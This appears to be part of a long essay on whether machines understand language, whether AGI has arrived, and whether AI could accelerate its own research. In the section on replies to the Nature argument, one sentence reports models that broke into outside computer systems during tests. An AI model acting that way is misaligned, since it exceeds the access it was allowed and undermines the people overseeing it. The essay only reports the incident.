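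The robot reply, from Yale, is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have some connection with the world. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply already accepts part of his case, that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagined the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and others move the limbs, but the man doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

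In the brain-simulator reply, researchers at Berkeley and MIT imagined a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story. They argued that if we deny that the program understands Chinese, we must also deny that she does. Searle replaced the program with a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man follows the rule book to open and close valves until the right answer comes out. Searle found it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He concluded that the simulation copies the pattern of the neurons' firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

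The answer depends largely on what kind of thing understanding is. A computer simulating a calculator really adds, although one simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Functionalists think understanding is more like adding. They hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system, so anything that plays the same role is the same mental state, whether it consists of neurons, transistors or water. Searle thought understanding was more like photosynthesis, which needs particular physical processes. He allowed that chemistry other than ours might also produce understanding, and called this an empirical question. But he didn't say which properties of the brain produce understanding, so nobody can check whether a computer has them.

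Neither side in this dispute has to predict that machines will fail at anything. Searle stipulated that the answers from the room are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". He also agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would rightly assume that it had a mind until we found out that it was only running a program. His argument therefore sets no limit on general competence. It rules out understanding through software alone, but it leaves open that machines could understand, since he regarded the brain as a machine and thought that an artificial one with the same causal powers would understand too.

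### Can anyone learn meaning from words alone?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad illustrated a related difficulty with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. If you tried to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary, every definition would lead to more symbols you couldn't read. You might still succeed, as scholars have in deciphering ancient scripts, because you already know another language and how the world works. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language this way. A computer that has only symbols is in a similar position to the first-language learner.

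Harnad's solution was to ground the basic words in the senses. A child sees many horses, learns which features distinguish them from donkeys, and attaches the word "horse" to those features. Once she has learned what "horse" and "stripes" mean in this way, she can learn from a sentence that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features, so he did not think grounding was beyond machines.

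Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They distinguished form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which links those forms to what a speaker intends to communicate. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes so good at predicting the replies that it can pass for one of the islanders, though it has never seen anything they talk about. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would be no help if one islander wrote that a bear was attacking and asked what to do with some sticks. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, explain that its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it pick out a coconut.

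The bear example is a weak part of the argument. A current language model can give sensible advice about bears because it was trained on a great deal of text about them, while the octopus had read only two people's chat. The coconut example is a stronger objection, but it applies only to systems that have only text. Bender and Koller accepted that other data could supply some meaning. The leading models now train on pictures as well, and they can run programs and receive the results. Searle would give these models the same answer he gave to the robot reply, but the octopus argument has less force against them.

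### Relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill question whether meaning depends on contact with things. "Justice" has a meaning, but nobody can point to it, and people can think about an accordion the size of an aphid although none exists. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps people have seen. We could recognise a stamp made of clear glass, or one bigger than a house, because a stamp is roughly something people buy and attach to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to others, such as payment and delivery.

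Text can reveal such relations because people wrote it with those concepts in mind. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the arrangement of colours. In other work they cite, models needed only a few examples to connect the words they had learned with real features of the world. An octopus that already had the right relations might need to see only a few objects before it could find the coconut.

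They also mention a result that bears on Harnad's dictionary. In 2017 Guillaume Lample and colleagues matched the words of two languages without any translated examples, by lining up the patterns that the words formed in each. This is roughly like recognising an unlabelled street plan as Paris by its shape. The result suggests that the relations between words contain far more information than the dictionary example implies. But the method matches one set of words to another, so somebody still has to know what the words in at least one of the languages mean.

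A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that relations between concepts don't fully determine what a word refers to. On Twin Earth, the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets connect the word "water" with rain, thirst and washing in exactly the same way. But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they treat reference as one part of meaning that matters for some concepts and not for others. They do not claim that language models' concepts fully match people's.

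### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw a different lesson from Putnam. If speakers' ideas don't fix what "water" refers to, perhaps the history of the word does. In their example, Luke reads a false sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete (Gödel did) and repeats it in a text message. Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but he has still said something false about him. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing. Luke's word refers to Peano because he learned the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. Philosophers call this view externalism, because what fixes the reference lies outside the speaker's head.

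A language model also gets its words from people who used them to refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't prevent its words from referring too. They compare it to an imaginary man, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates with other people only through a text screen. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most of us would take him to mean it. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, as Izzy seems to.

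Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that a language model's words mean nothing because the model lacks the necessary intentions. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. Using a name to refer to the same person others do also takes an intention. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. They argue that since a model has learned only to predict word fragments, any intentions it has are about fragments, not bats or emperors.

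Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case rests on the mistaken claim that a model represents "bat" with the same list of numbers whichever meaning applies. This is true only where the word enters the network. Later layers change the numbers according to the surrounding words, so the animal and the sports equipment get different representations. A model that has just read about a cave can therefore have an internal state that favours the animal and affects what it writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe people's unspoken intentions in a similar way, as connections between internal representations and behaviour. They could still reply that the model's states don't represent real bats.

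Experts are divided on whether machines understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also reports the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should settle the question by studying models' representations, not by thought experiments alone.

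### What researchers find inside models

Kenneth Li and colleagues did a simple study of this kind in 2022. They trained a small network on the moves of 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The network received each game only as a list of square names, such as "D3", with no board, colours or rules, and learned to predict the next one. Its predictions were almost always legal moves. Memory can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves did nearly as well when tested on those games.

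Li and colleagues then trained a second, simpler program, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong for 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with 26 per cent when the network was untrained. To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activity to match a board on which a disc had changed colour. Its predictions changed to the moves legal on that board, even for positions that could never occur in a real game. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network tracks which discs belong to the player about to move, rather than which are black or white.

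So training on form alone can produce an internal model of the thing that the symbols describe. This counts against the claim that such networks learn only which symbols tend to follow which. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and the network was trained on an enormous number of games. In two studies of larger worlds, networks learned to predict well without learning what a person would need to know to do the same. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid routes nearly every time, but the street map that its answers implied included streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent. In 2025 Vafa and others trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it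 produced a nonsensical law of gravity.

Studies of large language models have also found both kinds of evidence. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it gave the opposite of "small". Much of the activity was the same whether the question was in English, French or Chinese, which suggests that Claude represents the idea of smallness separately from any word for it. There is similar evidence from 2026, when Anthropic's researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for "ant" and the number of legs in the answer changed to match.

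Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the total, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to do the calculation separately.

Such findings support Piantadosi and Hill, who expected to find meaning in how a model's internal states relate to each other. The findings would not persuade Searle, because the man in his room could follow the Othello network's program by hand. He would still not know that he was playing a game, even though some of the numbers on his scratch paper would correspond to the discs on the board.

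### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A model's answers can also show a gap between explaining and doing, like the one in Claude's addition. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, which it did correctly. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme but, when asked, correctly said that its own words did not rhyme. The researchers named this problem after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

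Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A person who can define a haiku, for instance, can normally also recognise one. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly without interpreting the concept correctly, which means being able to judge whether any possible example fits it. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misjudges other examples. If models can do this, an exam that works for people may reveal very little about a model's understanding.

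To measure how often models can define a concept but fail to apply it, researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misjudged whether something was an example of it about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They failed 40 per cent of the time when they had to produce or edit an example.

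The researchers also had models judge their own examples. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about a third of the time. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2 per cent of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 used the concepts no better than most of the other models, so a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

These results are good evidence that a correct definition is a weaker sign of understanding in a model than in a person. They are less strong evidence that models misunderstand in ways no person could, because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tests. The researchers give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, but plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in a story about a marriage. Language models also read fragments of words and never hear them, so they have to learn which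 words rhyme from spelling and from what people write. This real but narrow gap in grounding may explain some of the literary failures. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Two questions in one

Arguments about whether machines understand often involve two different questions. One is whether a machine needs understanding to match people across the range of cognitive tasks. The other is whether understanding is a separate threshold, which a machine could fail to cross however well it performed. The answers depend on what "understanding" means.

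| Whose view | What it requires | Could behaviour reveal it? | Does general competence need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Knowledge of objects and causes that carries over to new situations | Yes, if the situations are new enough | Probably |
| Piantadosi and Hill | Concepts related to one another much as people's are | Partly, though researchers should also look inside | Probably |
| Harnad | Basic symbols connected to things through the senses | Largely, in a robot that can sort and name real objects | For physical work, yes |
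| Mandelkern and Linzen, on reference | Words with the right history of use | No | No |
| Searle | A physical system with causal powers like the brain's | No | No |

If Mitchell's account is right, understanding comes in degrees and machines already have some of it. The network that learned Othello had an accurate model of the board, but the one that learned New York had a poor model of the streets, which became clear when the researchers closed a few of them. A machine facing closed streets, unusual customers or a new disease needs a model good enough to let it adapt. A lack of this kind of understanding can limit general competence, but developers can test for understanding and train for it, so it isn't a separate barrier.

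Words can refer to things through their history of use, but this has almost no bearing on the speaker's competence. Luke can refer to Peano and still fail his logic exam. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words refer to things, the model might still be hopeless at dealing with those things.

Searle's kind of understanding has no bearing on competence either, because his example assumes perfect behaviour. A sceptic therefore can't use the Chinese room to predict that machines will never replace a good doctor or engineer. Someone who expects machines to fail at such work needs evidence like Mitchell's or Vafa's, and must accept that better performance would count against the prediction. It also means that nobody can answer Searle by pointing to a machine's achievements, even the proof of a famous theorem.

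Only his version in the table therefore makes understanding a fundamental threshold that a machine's abilities could never show it had crossed. More computing power and better training would not help settle whether a machine understands. That question requires a theory of which physical processes produce understanding and why, and nobody has one that both Searle's supporters and the functionalists accept.

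## Has the threshold already been crossed?

Achievements are the right evidence for general competence, though not for understanding in Searle's sense, and some people think machines have already achieved enough to demonstrate that competence. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist and a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in 2023 that "a threshold was reached" with ChatGPT, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Three years later, four academics in California made a much more detailed case.

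### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models have general intelligence, which they define, as is common, as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think we can judge other cases without one because people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

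Their standard has two parts. Breadth means ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well within each. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the researchers' university, lists what they do not require: perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, or superhuman ability. In outline, they reason as follows:

1. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
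2. A fair comparison applies the same standard to machines.
3. Current models do well across as wide a range of subjects as people we consider intelligent, and often do better.
4. So current models have general intelligence.

This is an inference to the best explanation. Intelligence becomes a better explanation as the evidence accumulates, though no single test is decisive. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, where another team at their university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues argued that models had reached the first two. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later may belong to the third, although an expert guided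 it.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their answers to several objections:

- Models have no body. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent.
- Models have no goals of their own. An oracle that only answered questions, but always answered correctly, would still be intelligent.
- Models have no picture of the world. All that takes is the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
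- Models invent facts. People also have false memories and assert them confidently.
- Models need far more examples than children do. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

The third answer's test is harder than it may seem, because the network that learned New York's taxi routes did badly once some streets were closed. The chess example is the least convincing. A master's years of training don't matter in today's game, but a master can also learn a new opening this week and remember it next month. Released models have trouble with that, so the objection is about both how slowly a model learned and what it can still learn after release.

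### The replies

Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noted that the argument in *Nature* changes its standard partway through. If AGI means doing almost everything people can do, then people are the standard by definition, and it isn't a bias to point out that a machine can't control a body. An alien that communicated only by radio could be intelligent and still fall short of AGI. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) likewise objects that the argument switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The criticism is sound, because a mind can be general without matching people at everything. The argument is much better evidence that machines have general intelligence than that they have AGI.

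The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A large enough table with a stored answer to every possible message would pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. For messages of 100 characters, with 30 characters to choose from, the table would need about 10¹⁴⁸ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build it and only wants to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He is right about that, but real models can't be using such a table, so it doesn't explain how they produce their answers.

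His comparison with fruit is more useful. You can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that the shop also sells convincing fakes. We know that engineers trained language models to imitate human writing, so their fluent answers are weaker evidence than a person's would be. That is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar problems and study how they work inside, but not to ignore their successes.

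Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, denies that human minds and built systems are comparable. He argues that we have to explain human behaviour by intelligence because we don't know how the mind produces it. People designed language models to predict the next word fragment, and he thinks this known mechanism explains their behaviour without any intelligence. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully explain what it did.

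No computer could pass that test, since everything a computer does follows from its program, its data and its inputs. People would also fail it if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, but a full explanation of how people think would hardly show that they don't. Knowing how developers trained a model also isn't enough to know what it learned. Researchers needed separate experiments to find out that Claude adds numbers by a different method from the one it describes.

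Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus rely less on principle in their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that high test scores are poor evidence of flexibility in the real world. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had never seen before, yet nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason. They also cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models stayed confident.

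Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that models lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Some of these criticisms quickly became outdated. By May 2026 METR could no longer measure the longest tasks that models could finish, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes models that went further than their testers expected and broke into outside computer systems during tests. Models do still depend on people in many settings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse others of redefining AGI in economic terms, but Gubrud's original definition already referred to industrial and military work.

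### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people would look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the moment when AGI was created. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said in an interview. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

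Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Brockman was launching a product, and Huang wrote in his post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's systems and that another 400,000 Nvidia chips were on the way, according to The Free Press Journal. Huang had also said in March that AGI was already here, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) noted that this was an unusual test of AGI. TechSpot (2026) reports that Huang later called the milestone senseless on an earnings call. On the day of his September post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

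Gary Marcus, one of the three academics who replied to the *Nature* article, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also found that neither executive had named a test. The society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. These range from Turing's imitation game to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

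The comparison produced no overall verdict, because there is no generally accepted test of AGI and nobody had tried Astra on several of the proposed ones. Astra's results on practical work were mixed: OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a system can complete business tasks that involve several programs.

### Scoring ten abilities

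Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, had already proposed a way to measure the gap. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To turn this into a score, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's test results relate to one another. They divided intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each, adapted tests designed for people, and graded two OpenAI models:

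| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored zero out of ten for storing memories, because it couldn't recall a conversation from the day before or keep to a rule it had learned that week. It lost four points for inventing facts. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide such gaps by giving models very long contexts or a search tool. They warn that a system scoring 90 per cent overall but zero for memory would still be badly impaired.

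GPT-5's total depends on how much each domain counts. It got 29 points out of 30 in the first three domains, which resemble school subjects, and 28 out of 70 in the other seven. If those three domains counted double, its total would rise to 66 per cent. Some of the lost points also have little to do with thinking. For example, GPT-5 got nothing for how fast it could move a pointer.

These grades date from October 2025, and newer models would probably do better. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback). Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that Astra would earn that point. But a model that stored no lasting memories could not score above 90 per cent.

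### What Google DeepMind would require

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, also divide intelligence into ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- producing speech, text and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- awareness of one's own thinking
- control of one's own behaviour, including planning

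Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the other faculties. Evaluators would test a system on each faculty with varied tasks that its developers had never seen, and an independent body would check the results. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the share of adults the system beat on each faculty. Evaluators would not average the results into one score, so excellent reasoning could not make up for poor learning.

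One of their hypothetical systems scores above the median adult on all ten faculties, and they expect such a system to do well in many real settings. Most people would not meet this standard. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, only about one in eleven would. This supports the complaint by Chen and colleagues that critics demand more of machines than of individual people. But there is a reason to demand more of machines, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, whereas an office can make up for one employee's weakness by hiring someone with different strengths.

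Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce these profiles. There are large gaps for attention, learning, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking, and many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on them.

### Driving, robots and eight-year-olds

Two days after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, Elon Musk wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model. Yann LeCun replied that there was still no "level-5" self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does without training. LeCun has a commercial interest too. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind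 Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company had raised $1.03 billion to develop an alternative to language models.

Other users objected that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving (NDTV, 2026). Both points are fair. Waymo's taxis drive without anyone at the wheel, but only in areas the company has approved. A study its researchers published in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles, found about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The company ran the study itself, and the figure is rough because such crashes are rare. Even so, it is good evidence that machines can drive safely in areas they have been prepared for.

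That preparation took Google and Waymo more than a decade, so the taxis don't refute LeCun's point about how quickly people learn. He had already said in a 2022 interview, ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that even level-5 cars might be possible without common sense, given an enormous amount of engineering. By that reasoning, even a perfect self-driving car would not show that machines had general intelligence.

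Robots are better evidence for his view. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in, although it often made mistakes. Later that year, the winner of a contest in which simulated robots attempted 50 household chores scored about 26 per cent, even with credit for partly finished chores. Robots may have improved since, but that is far below what an eight-year-old can do when asked to clear the table.

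Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skill out of their score because they want to measure only the mind, while Burnell and colleagues include control of movement. Leaving physical skill out entirely is a problem because tasks like clearing a table take a good deal of thought, such as noticing that a glass is too close to the edge.

### Words and facts

Even "general" has more than one meaning. Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models. Among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, a single factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical tests of people. The figure fell to 64 per cent among models released after September 2024, when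 reasoning models appeared. The groups contained only eight and four models, so the drop may be partly chance. If the drop is real, models became less general in this sense while becoming more capable.

The verdict on present machines changes with the definition:

| Whose standard | What it requires | Have machines met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth like an individual person's | Yes |
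| Psychologists, as applied by Krakauer | Models that do well on one test do well on others | Yes, but perhaps less than in 2023 |
| Fridman's question to Huang | Build a technology company worth $1 billion | Huang thinks they could, but he has not shown it |
| OpenAI | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten domains | No, mainly because of memory |
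| Burnell and colleagues, second profile | Beat the median adult on all ten faculties | Not yet measured, but learning and memory are likely failures |
| Gubrud | Replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation | No, because robots are not good enough |

Much of this disagreement is about how to define AGI. Chen and colleagues could agree with Hendrycks and colleagues on every test result and still give the opposite answer, because a lack of lasting memory rules out AGI only under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories, but it would be odd to say that he therefore lacked a general mind. Today's models likewise have general minds in the sense that matters to Chen and colleagues. But they don't match people across the range of cognitive tasks, because they can't learn a job over several months, as most adults can.

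People also disagree about the facts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect models to become unreliable when conditions differ from those of the tests, while Brockman and Huang evidently expect them to stay reliable. No one knows how far written notes can replace lasting memory, either. An employer could investigate both questions by giving a machine a new recruit's job for six months, with the training and supervision that a person would get. If it still needed the same corrections in the sixth month as in the first week, it would not be a satisfactory employee, even if it met some definition of AGI.

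## Could machines improve themselves without human researchers?

Machines would cross the self-improvement threshold only if they did AI research without people and each generation sped up the development of the next. AI systems already do much of the work at the leading AI companies, but people still direct it. Whether progress would keep accelerating without people depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

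### Explosion or fizzle

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Only a few thousand people now do research on the most advanced AI. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary of a September 2026 paper, points out that companies could add the equivalent of millions more by copying a machine researcher. These machines' discoveries would make the next generation more capable or cheaper to run, so it could do even more research.

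Good's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

Economists describe these returns with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much a machine can do with a given amount of computation, so when it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many machine researchers.

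Suppose machines do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time cumulative research doubles, the machine workforce grows by a factor of 2ʳ. The next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes 2/2ʳ, or 2¹⁻ʳ, times as long. If r is 1.2, the workforce grows 2.3-fold and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows 1.74-fold and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

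| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 times | 64 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 4 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3 months |
| 3.6 | 0.16 times | Half a second |

If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. That can't happen, because software can't become infinitely efficient. The half-second in the last row is also unrealistic, because nobody can train and test a new model that quickly. The formula can show whether progress would speed up at first, but not where it would end.

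Progress would also continue for a long time if r were below 1. With r at 0.8 and a first doubling that took a year, cumulative research would double about 18 times by 2100. Software would become about 20,000 times as efficient, unless it reached a limit first. By then, machines might match people in everything without their progress ever having accelerated.

### Estimates of r

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate r by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the research effort behind it, measured by staff and by computing power for experiments. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, the border between explosion and fizzle.

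The estimate is very uncertain. Another study they cite finds that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 if research effort still triples. A third finds growth of 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones, which would make r about 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. The method also assumes steady progress, so it would stop working if progress accelerated.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, used a central value of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that full automation would produce more than three years of progress in one year. An earlier study of the chess program Stockfish found an r of about 0.8.

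The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on the blog noahpinion. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much research as the one before, but it also doubles the workforce, so progress still speeds up. To prevent an explosion, ideas would have to get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

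### Do experiments set the pace?

The main objection to an intelligence explosion is that extra researchers can't replace the computing power that experiments need. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and nearly all the rest for experiments. If a company ran a million machine researchers without buying more chips, most would be waiting to test their ideas.

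Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and people spend five of them thinking and writing code and the other five waiting for experiments to run. Infinitely fast researchers would still need five weeks, so they would only double the project's speed. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already met a version of it. In June 2026, the company reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code being added to its software, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that people's ability to review the code has become the constraint.

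Economists have tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu compared spending on staff and computing at four AI companies. Labour was a good substitute for computing in one version of their model, but a very poor one in the other, which allowed for the growing size of the largest models. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments or have to test ideas at nearly full scale, and the data could not settle that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu later wrote with Cunningham, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

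In another 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the best algorithms save much more computation in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an extreme case in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either the quality of its algorithms or that same compute, whichever is lower. With 100 units of compute, raising the quality of the algorithms from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

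But researchers may have found algorithms like these because their companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at a small scale. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom noahpinion quotes, argues that machines can check their answers in AI research, as they can in mathematics, where this has helped them a great deal.

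Some kinds of AI research are quicker to test than others. A program can check within minutes whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a new design works in a large model may take weeks of expensive training. Machines could therefore make rapid progress that soon runs out. For example, if training consists of two processes that cost the same, and machines can improve only one of them, they can at most halve the total cost.

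The supply of chips is unlikely to stay fixed over a century. AI companies can use their revenue to buy more chips, which adds a second feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could make progress accelerate even if better software alone would not. The loop would be slower than one based on software, because factories and power stations take years to build, but a forecast to 2100 has to allow for it.

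### How much AI research do machines do?

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. This means AI systems completed the work with only high-level supervision, according to GovAI, and the share had been about 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate the work. The figure also doesn't measure how important the work was. If Claude ran every routine test and people still chose every new design, the share could be large even though progress depended almost entirely on people.

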